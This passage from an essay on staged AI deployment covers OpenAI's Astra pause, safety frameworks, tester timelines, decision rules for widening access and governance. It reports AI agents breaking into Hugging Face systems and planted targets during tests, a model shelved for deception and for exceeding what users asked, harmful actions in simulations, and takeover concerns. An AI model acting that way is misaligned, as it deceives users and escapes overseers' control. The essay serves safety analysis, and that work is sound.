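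OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. It thus applied the "unsafe until shown otherwise" rule from the first section before anyone outside the company had access.

OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security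 requirements in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that used cyber jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into planted targets instead of doing the assigned task | 56% | 0% |

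OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face incident and switched off the safeguards that normally surround the models. Astra improved greatly on the previous model, but that does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the jailbreak requests, so OpenAI was relying on classifiers and account monitoring to stop most of those. *Path to Astra* gives no failure rate for all the layers of protection combined.

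It also does not give the number of tests behind the zero result. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent if there were 20 tests, but only about 0.3 percent if there were 1,000. Either bound would apply only to situations like those tested.

OpenAI opened the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give it to paying users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. A few days is long enough to find crashes and obvious misbehaviour but too short for slow harms to surface, so the first stage can have added only a little to the evidence OpenAI already had. OpenAI also introduced an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from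 internal use.

### A model that did not pass

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

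Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version's failure is a good reason not to assume that one model's safety record applies to another, even within the same family. Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI this time held back a model over its behaviour, close to a planned launch. But OpenAI did not publish a numerical threshold with its explanation, so outsiders could not tell how narrowly the model had failed or whether earlier models would have passed.

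### What the frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version discussed here: September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement | A model reaches a High or Critical capability level | A model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | A model reaches a critical capability level |
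| What the company needs | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A published analysis of the model's risks | An adequate safety case before general release |
| Who judges it | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

None of these requirements includes a sample size, an accepted probability of a wrong decision or a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. They depend on words such as "sufficiently", "significantly" and "adequate", which the company itself interprets. They cover what a model can do and how good its safeguards are, but none specifies how many sessions a system must complete at one stage before moving to the next.

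The companies do use numbers elsewhere. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous acceleration of research is whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress over a sustained period. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity during development. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports a kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. This is a useful measurement of failures in use, but without a tolerated rate, a reader can't tell whether 0.01 percent was acceptable. If a model produced 100 million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01 percent would mean nearly 10,000 such actions daily.

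Precise error rates would be hard to set for some of the most serious risks. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest sign of danger came from a harmless exercise. Six two-person teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general biologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

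With six teams, such a result is weak evidence either way. If specialist knowledge made no difference, general teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. They could also do so if specialists had a modest advantage. A company cannot repeat this exercise thousands of times, but it could state beforehand which results would lead it to restrict a model. Otherwise it can decide what an ambiguous result means after seeing it. In this case Anthropic acted cautiously and sent most biology requests to a weaker model, even though it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold.

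OpenAI has said it will revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment, and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It did not quantify "stronger" in that announcement. A developer could start with the tolerated rate and error budget from the first section, at least for harms common enough to count.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers can check a company's judgement, but they need time to do so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models says that at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, with human spot checks, and miclchen advises readers to check the original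 documents. The last row below comes directly from Anthropic's system card:

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or about three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
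| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards (June 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days, with testing still under way at release |

GPT-5 came closest to the EU figure. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but its evaluation took three weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 at two to three weeks. These examples may not be typical, since many developers never disclose how long testers had. The version testers receive can also differ from the one released.

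Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken much longer. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its Fable 5 findings were interim results from a "compressed testing window" and did not compare the safeguards' robustness with that of others. Nobody knows how far its testers would have got in 20 business days, so the absence of a universal jailbreak at launch partly reflects when Anthropic chose to launch.

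Testers depend on developers for access. Anthropic did not let the Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although it had let the Institute test Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict how the model behaves in real use.

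## How fast should access be widened, and how high should the bar be?

The companies' frameworks do not specify how sure a developer must be that a system is safe before widening access. Under elementary decision theory, the developer can set that level by comparing the harm of expanding an unsafe system with the harm of holding back a safe one.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, L the loss from a false call, and C the cost of holding back a safe system. Expanding is the better choice if

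p × L < (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p < 1 / (1 + L/C).

If expanding access to a dangerous system would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should expand only when the probability of danger is below 1 percent. At exactly 1 percent, the expected harms are equal, since 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1. If expanding would do only four times as much harm, the limit is 20 percent.

After the opening pilot's 10,000 clean sessions, the probability that the system was bad was about 9 percent. A developer that expands at that point is in effect assuming that wrongly declaring the system safe is at most about ten times as bad as waiting. If it considered that mistake 99 times as bad as waiting, it would need about 36,000 clean sessions, or about 66,000 if it had started out 80 percent sure that the system was bad. These figures are low because the example allows only two rates of severe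 events, one per 10,000 sessions or one per 100,000, and ruling out the rates in between takes far more sessions.

A bigger next stage does not necessarily need a higher bar. Doubling the number of users doubles both the harm from an unsafe system and the benefit from a safe one, so L/C stays the same. The ratio rises if harm grows faster than use, for example because one user publishes a jailbreak that others can use, or if a problem would take longer to notice.

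### What another stage would teach

This rule ignores what the developer could learn. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe system to everyone would cause a loss of 99 units a month, and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 1 unit a month. Full release has an expected loss of 4.95 units in the first month, compared with 0.95 for holding the system back, so the developer should not release it to everyone.

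Releasing the system to 1 percent of the public for a month reduces both the harm and the benefit a hundredfold. By the rule alone, this stage is also a bad bet, with a net expected loss of about 0.04 units. But if the month would reliably show whether the system is unsafe, the developer has a 95 percent chance of being able to open it to everyone afterwards, and each month of full access is worth 1 unit, so the information is worth far more than the expected loss.

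The small stage is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. If the harm takes two months to surface, a one-month stage exposes people and teaches the developer almost nothing about it. The same is true of waiting. Suppose another round would catch an unsafe system with probability d, and the developer will expand unless it does. Ignoring false alarms, the round is worth waiting for if

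p × d × L > (1 − p) × C.

Another 10,000 sessions with the bad system would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one severe event. With L/C at 99, such a round is worth waiting for if p is above about 1.6 percent, but a round that could not detect the bad system is not worth waiting for at any p.

Some evidence, such as results from supervised attacks and late reports from past sessions, requires no new exposure. A developer should generally use this evidence before it admits more people.

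### Steps that cannot be reversed

Rollback limits L because harm continues only until the developer notices the problem and withdraws the system. If an unsafe system causes 100 severe events a day and the developer needs 30 days to notice and react, the total is 3,000 events. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy could keep running it. Three years of use at the same rate would cause about 110,000 events, roughly 36 times as many. A ratio of 99 would rise to about 3,600, and the highest acceptable probability of danger would fall from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

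Publishing weights may also bring lasting benefits, but C includes only what is lost by waiting. A developer that waits a month can still publish the weights, but it can't take them back once they are published. It therefore makes sense to start with steps that can be undone, such as hosted access for a limited group, and to learn from them before taking a permanent step.

Hosted access is only partly reversible, because withdrawing a model does not erase instructions it has already given to someone building a weapon. Training also creates a risk that is hard to undo, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company can end public or internal use of a model, but someone might steal the weights as long as the company has them.

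### How software companies set the pace

Software companies release thousands of updates a year, so they have tried to automate the choice of how fast to expand access to each one. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), many firms gradually raise the share of users who receive a new version, typically choosing the users at random at each stage. The practice was inspired by the phases of clinical trials.

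Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system they developed at Uber. In their example, a new feature goes to 1 percent of users on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version. A sequential test compares the groups continuously on measures such as app crashes and completed orders, and alerts engineers if the new version is doing worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that silence from this test does not prove a feature harmless, because the sample may be too small. They therefore use a separate method to set the pace:

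- A *time-based* ramp-up follows a fixed schedule unless there is an alert.
- A *power-based* ramp-up gives the feature to as many users as the test needs to detect a decline of a chosen size, for example an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent decline within a week.
- A *risk-based* ramp-up sets a limit on the total loss and expands as fast as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit below a chosen level.

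Suppose the engineers at a taxi company accept a 10 percent chance that a feature loses them more than 1,000 trips. Their best estimate is that the feature has no effect on the number of trips, with a standard deviation of 0.5 trips per 100 users. There is then a 10 percent chance that it loses more than about 0.64 trips per 100 users, so they can give it to at most 156,000 users. If more data halve the standard deviation and the best estimate is still zero, the limit doubles to 312,000.

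Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a week of data from a real feature that had caused no harm. They ran 200 trials of each method with the data as they were, and 200 in which they added an artificial change of about 5 percent to the new version's results:

| Ramp-up | Hours to detect a harmful feature | Hours to fully release a harmless one | Harmful trials that exceeded the loss limit |
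|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based method was the fastest in both cases and exceeded the limit no more often than the slow schedule, although it slightly missed its 10 percent target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings could change the ranking.

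Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set a single loss budget for the whole release. They treat the release as a *batched bandit* problem, in which an algorithm uses results from earlier batches to decide how many people in the next batch get the new version. The developer chooses the budget and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, then divides that chance among the stages. With five stages and a 5 percent chance overall, each stage gets about 1 percent. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget remains and finds the largest group that keeps the chance of exceeding it within the stage's share. If no group is small enough, the release stops.

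In 5,000 simulated releases of each kind, the method exceeded its budget about 1.2 percent of the time, well below the 5 percent allowed. It failed when the new version became more harmful with each stage, because it based each group's size on earlier, milder results. An AI system that attracts more abusers as it spreads could produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues also found that saving some of the budget for later stages helped when a feature started badly and then improved, because enough remained to expand quickly.

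Neither method transfers directly to severe events, because both were designed for outcomes common enough to measure in thousands of users. A developer comparing an old and a new assistant would need nearly 2 million sessions with each to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that severe events had doubled from one to two per 100,000 sessions. Under both methods, a feature also counts as acceptable until there is evidence that it isn't.

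A developer can still use the loss budget to limit the size of the next stage. If it will accept at most ten severe events in that stage, assuming they occur at the upper-bound rate from the rule of three, the stage can be only about 3.3 times as large as the record without severe events, however long that record is.

### A plan from start to finish

Suppose the developer has finished its pilot with 1,000 people and eventually wants to open the assistant to everyone. It plans an intermediate stage to show that the system causes fewer than one severe event per 100,000 sessions, with an error budget of 5 percent.

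A single look at the data would require about 300,000 clean sessions. The developer wants three chances to pass, so it gives each look a third of the error budget, or 1.67 percent. The first look then requires

−ln(0.0167) × 100,000 ≈ 410,000 clean sessions.

The developer has planted simulated incidents and found that its monitoring detects about half of them, so it doubles the requirement to 820,000. The later looks allow for a few reported events:

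| Look | Sessions needed | Reported severe events allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,210,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,560,000 | 2 |

A system exactly at the limit has about a 3.3 percent chance of passing, less than the 5 percent allowed, because the looks share data. A system with one severe event per million sessions passes about 96 percent of the time, usually at the first look. A system at half the limit passes less than a third of the time, so the developer needs a system with a rate well below the limit.

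Next, the developer decides how many people to admit. It counts only sessions at least two months old, to allow for late reports, and expects ten sessions per person each month:

| People admitted | Months until the first look | Total sessions by then | Severe events by then, if the system is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 million | 10 |
| 30,000 | 4.7 | 1.4 million | 14 |
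| 100,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 million | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 21 million | 210 |

Admitting a million people instead of 100,000 saves only about three weeks, because most of the time is spent waiting for reports, and it exposes people to more than seven times as much harm. The developer chooses to admit 30,000, which takes about two months longer than admitting 100,000 but halves the possible harm. The developer admits them over several weeks, so that obvious faults appear while few people are affected, and starts counting the time once all of them have access. The second and third looks would come after about six and seven months.

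The mix of users matters as much as their number. The developer draws the 30,000 users by lottery from a public waiting list. It sets quotas so that each type of use, such as coding, medical questions and agents that can change files, has at least the share expected in public use. If some types had only half their public share, the public rate could be up to twice the rate in this stage, and the developer would have to halve the limit to compensate.

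People who intend harm won't identify themselves to fill a quota, so the developer tests adversarial use separately. It assumes these people will account for at most 2 percent of public sessions and allows them to add at most one severe event per 100,000 sessions overall. The system may therefore fail severely in at most one of every 2,000 adversarial sessions. By the rule of three, hired attackers must complete 6,000 sessions without causing a severe failure. Because the attackers are supervised, the developer detects nearly every failure and doesn't need to wait for late reports.

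Before the stage begins, the developer writes down what it will do:

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Expand | The system passes one of the three looks and the attack test, and every stratum has its expected share of sessions |
| Hold | The system has not yet passed, detection falls below one-half, or a severe event has no explanation yet |
| Roll back | Two reported severe events come from the same block of 100,000 sessions, or one occurs that the safeguards should have made impossible |

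Rollback requires much weaker evidence than expansion. A bad system, with one severe event per 10,000 sessions, would meet the rollback condition in 96 percent of blocks once the reports had arrived. A system with one per million would meet it in about one block in 800. A severe event counts towards rollback as soon as someone reports it, even if its session is too recent to count towards expansion.

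If the developer changes the model, the new version needs its own count and a share of the remaining error budget. If the system fails all three looks, the developer keeps access at 30,000 people while working on a better version. Adding a fourth look would break the 5 percent guarantee.

The result also has to satisfy the decision rule. Suppose the developer initially saw a 20 percent chance that the system was at the limit and an 80 percent chance that it was ten times safer. Passing lowers the chance that it is at the limit to about 0.9 percent, which just satisfies the rule if wrongly declaring the system safe is 99 times as bad as waiting. If the developer had initially put the chance that the system was at the limit at 80 percent, passing would still leave it at about 12 percent, and the developer would need a much smaller error budget.

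### The dispute about waiting

This plan keeps the assistant from most of the public for at least five months. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether such delays make anyone safer.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that delaying public release may do harm. The main risk it describes is that an AI helping a company build its successors will shape their goals. By the time the public could use a successor capable of taking over, it would probably be too late to intervene. If a company delays only the public release, its internal research continues and the gap between internal and public systems widens. Outsiders then have less time to understand and prepare for the new capabilities, and power becomes more concentrated. The note tentatively recommends against delaying public release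 unless the company also slows development and internal use.

In the decision rule, a wider gap increases C, the cost of waiting. The note's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The note's author thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

The note concedes that once models pose a real risk of misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also calls faster AI research by rival companies using the released model "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Its argument has little bearing on more ordinary dangers, such as an assistant that deletes customers' files. The note estimates that releases to selected partners miss most of the benefits of a public release, but a lottery among the public would probably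 preserve more of them, since 30,000 ordinary users can tell others what the system does.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes closing the gap by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. That would let everyone see what the companies are working with. It would also give a developer another reason to declare a system safe too early, because its own researchers could not use the system until it did.

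METR argues that a model can be dangerous before its release, so testing it just before release is too late for some risks. Thieves could steal the model from the company's computers, employees could misuse it, and an AI agent with its own goals could sabotage research. METR wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and monitor that use. It still considers tests before public release necessary.

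*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, so METR's point covers a substantial period. But internal use also provides evidence. Limited use by staff can reveal failures that tests missed, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A developer can address both concerns by treating internal use as its own stage, starting with a few closely monitored staff.

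annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum period of testing before any internal use. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps ten at first and eventually 90. An auditor could allow earlier use of a particular version in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

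Outsiders can check a filing date much more easily than a claim that testing was thorough. miclchen notes that the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, so even ten days would be longer than it had. But a developer could let the days pass with little testing, and even thorough tests may miss problems that appear only in real use. The rule would also cover only models substantially more capable than earlier ones. The developer would make that judgement first, although it would face a penalty if it was wrong.

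In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), suggests a longer wait for a narrower purpose, in which companies would not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. If the pause in general release lasts much longer than 14 days, the gap that worries the AI Futures Project could widen.

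The proposed wait might slow progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

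Lifland supports the wait but thinks it is far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

These estimates measure how much a wait slows progress, not how much testers would learn from it. Sixty days would give outside testers a little over twice as long as the EU code's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days), which could be valuable even if progress barely slowed. It would still be too short for some late harms, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip in Philadelphia.

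### Who should make the call?

A developer can follow the decision rule honestly and still expand access too early, because it does not bear all of the loss. Suppose society loses 99 times as much from a false declaration of safety as from waiting, but the developer bears only a tenth of the first loss and all of the second. The developer's own ratio is then 9.9, so it will expand once the probability of danger falls to about 9 percent, which is almost exactly its level after the opening pilot, instead of waiting for 1 percent.

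The simplest protection is to fix the criteria in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and development as one of those elements, but if a condition has no number, the developer can interpret it after seeing the results. If the developer publishes the full plan first, including the planned looks at the data, the waiting period and the definition of a severe event, outsiders can check whether it kept to the plan.

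Fixed criteria cover only the harms that someone thought to include. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed its release tests because none of them measured flattery. A developer therefore needs room for judgement as well. It could let a named group of staff hold an expansion that meets the criteria, but let nobody approve one that fails them. AP has a similar safeguard in its most important close election races, where one doubtful member of the decision team can prevent a call.

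The developer would still control the evidence. An outside auditor could confirm which version was running, plant simulated incidents, review a random sample of sessions and do the final calculation. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators would help with the short testing periods described earlier because they don't have to wait for a finished model.

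Auditors have their own limits. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor may also hesitate to deliver bad news if the developer chooses and pays them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* argues that voluntary commitments are a start but real safety requires enforceable standards and independent oversight.

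Governments can enforce standards, but they know less about the systems than the companies do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late leaves people exposed to serious risks. It proposes that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach, which produces evidence for later rules but does not by itself stop a developer from expanding.

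Amodei would go further and let the government block public releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he expects judgements to be disputed under any process because the science of risk assessment is still weak. The order against Fable 5 led to such a dispute because the government and Anthropic had not agreed on a standard for a recall.

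A government may also have its own reasons to decide badly. It might approve a powerful model because it wants to use it, or hold back a safe one because voters will blame it for a disaster but not for delayed benefits. Published criteria would make both harder. Someone would still have to choose the tolerated rate of severe events, and the people exposed to the risk should have more say in that than the company selling the system. In aviation, a public regulator already makes that choice.
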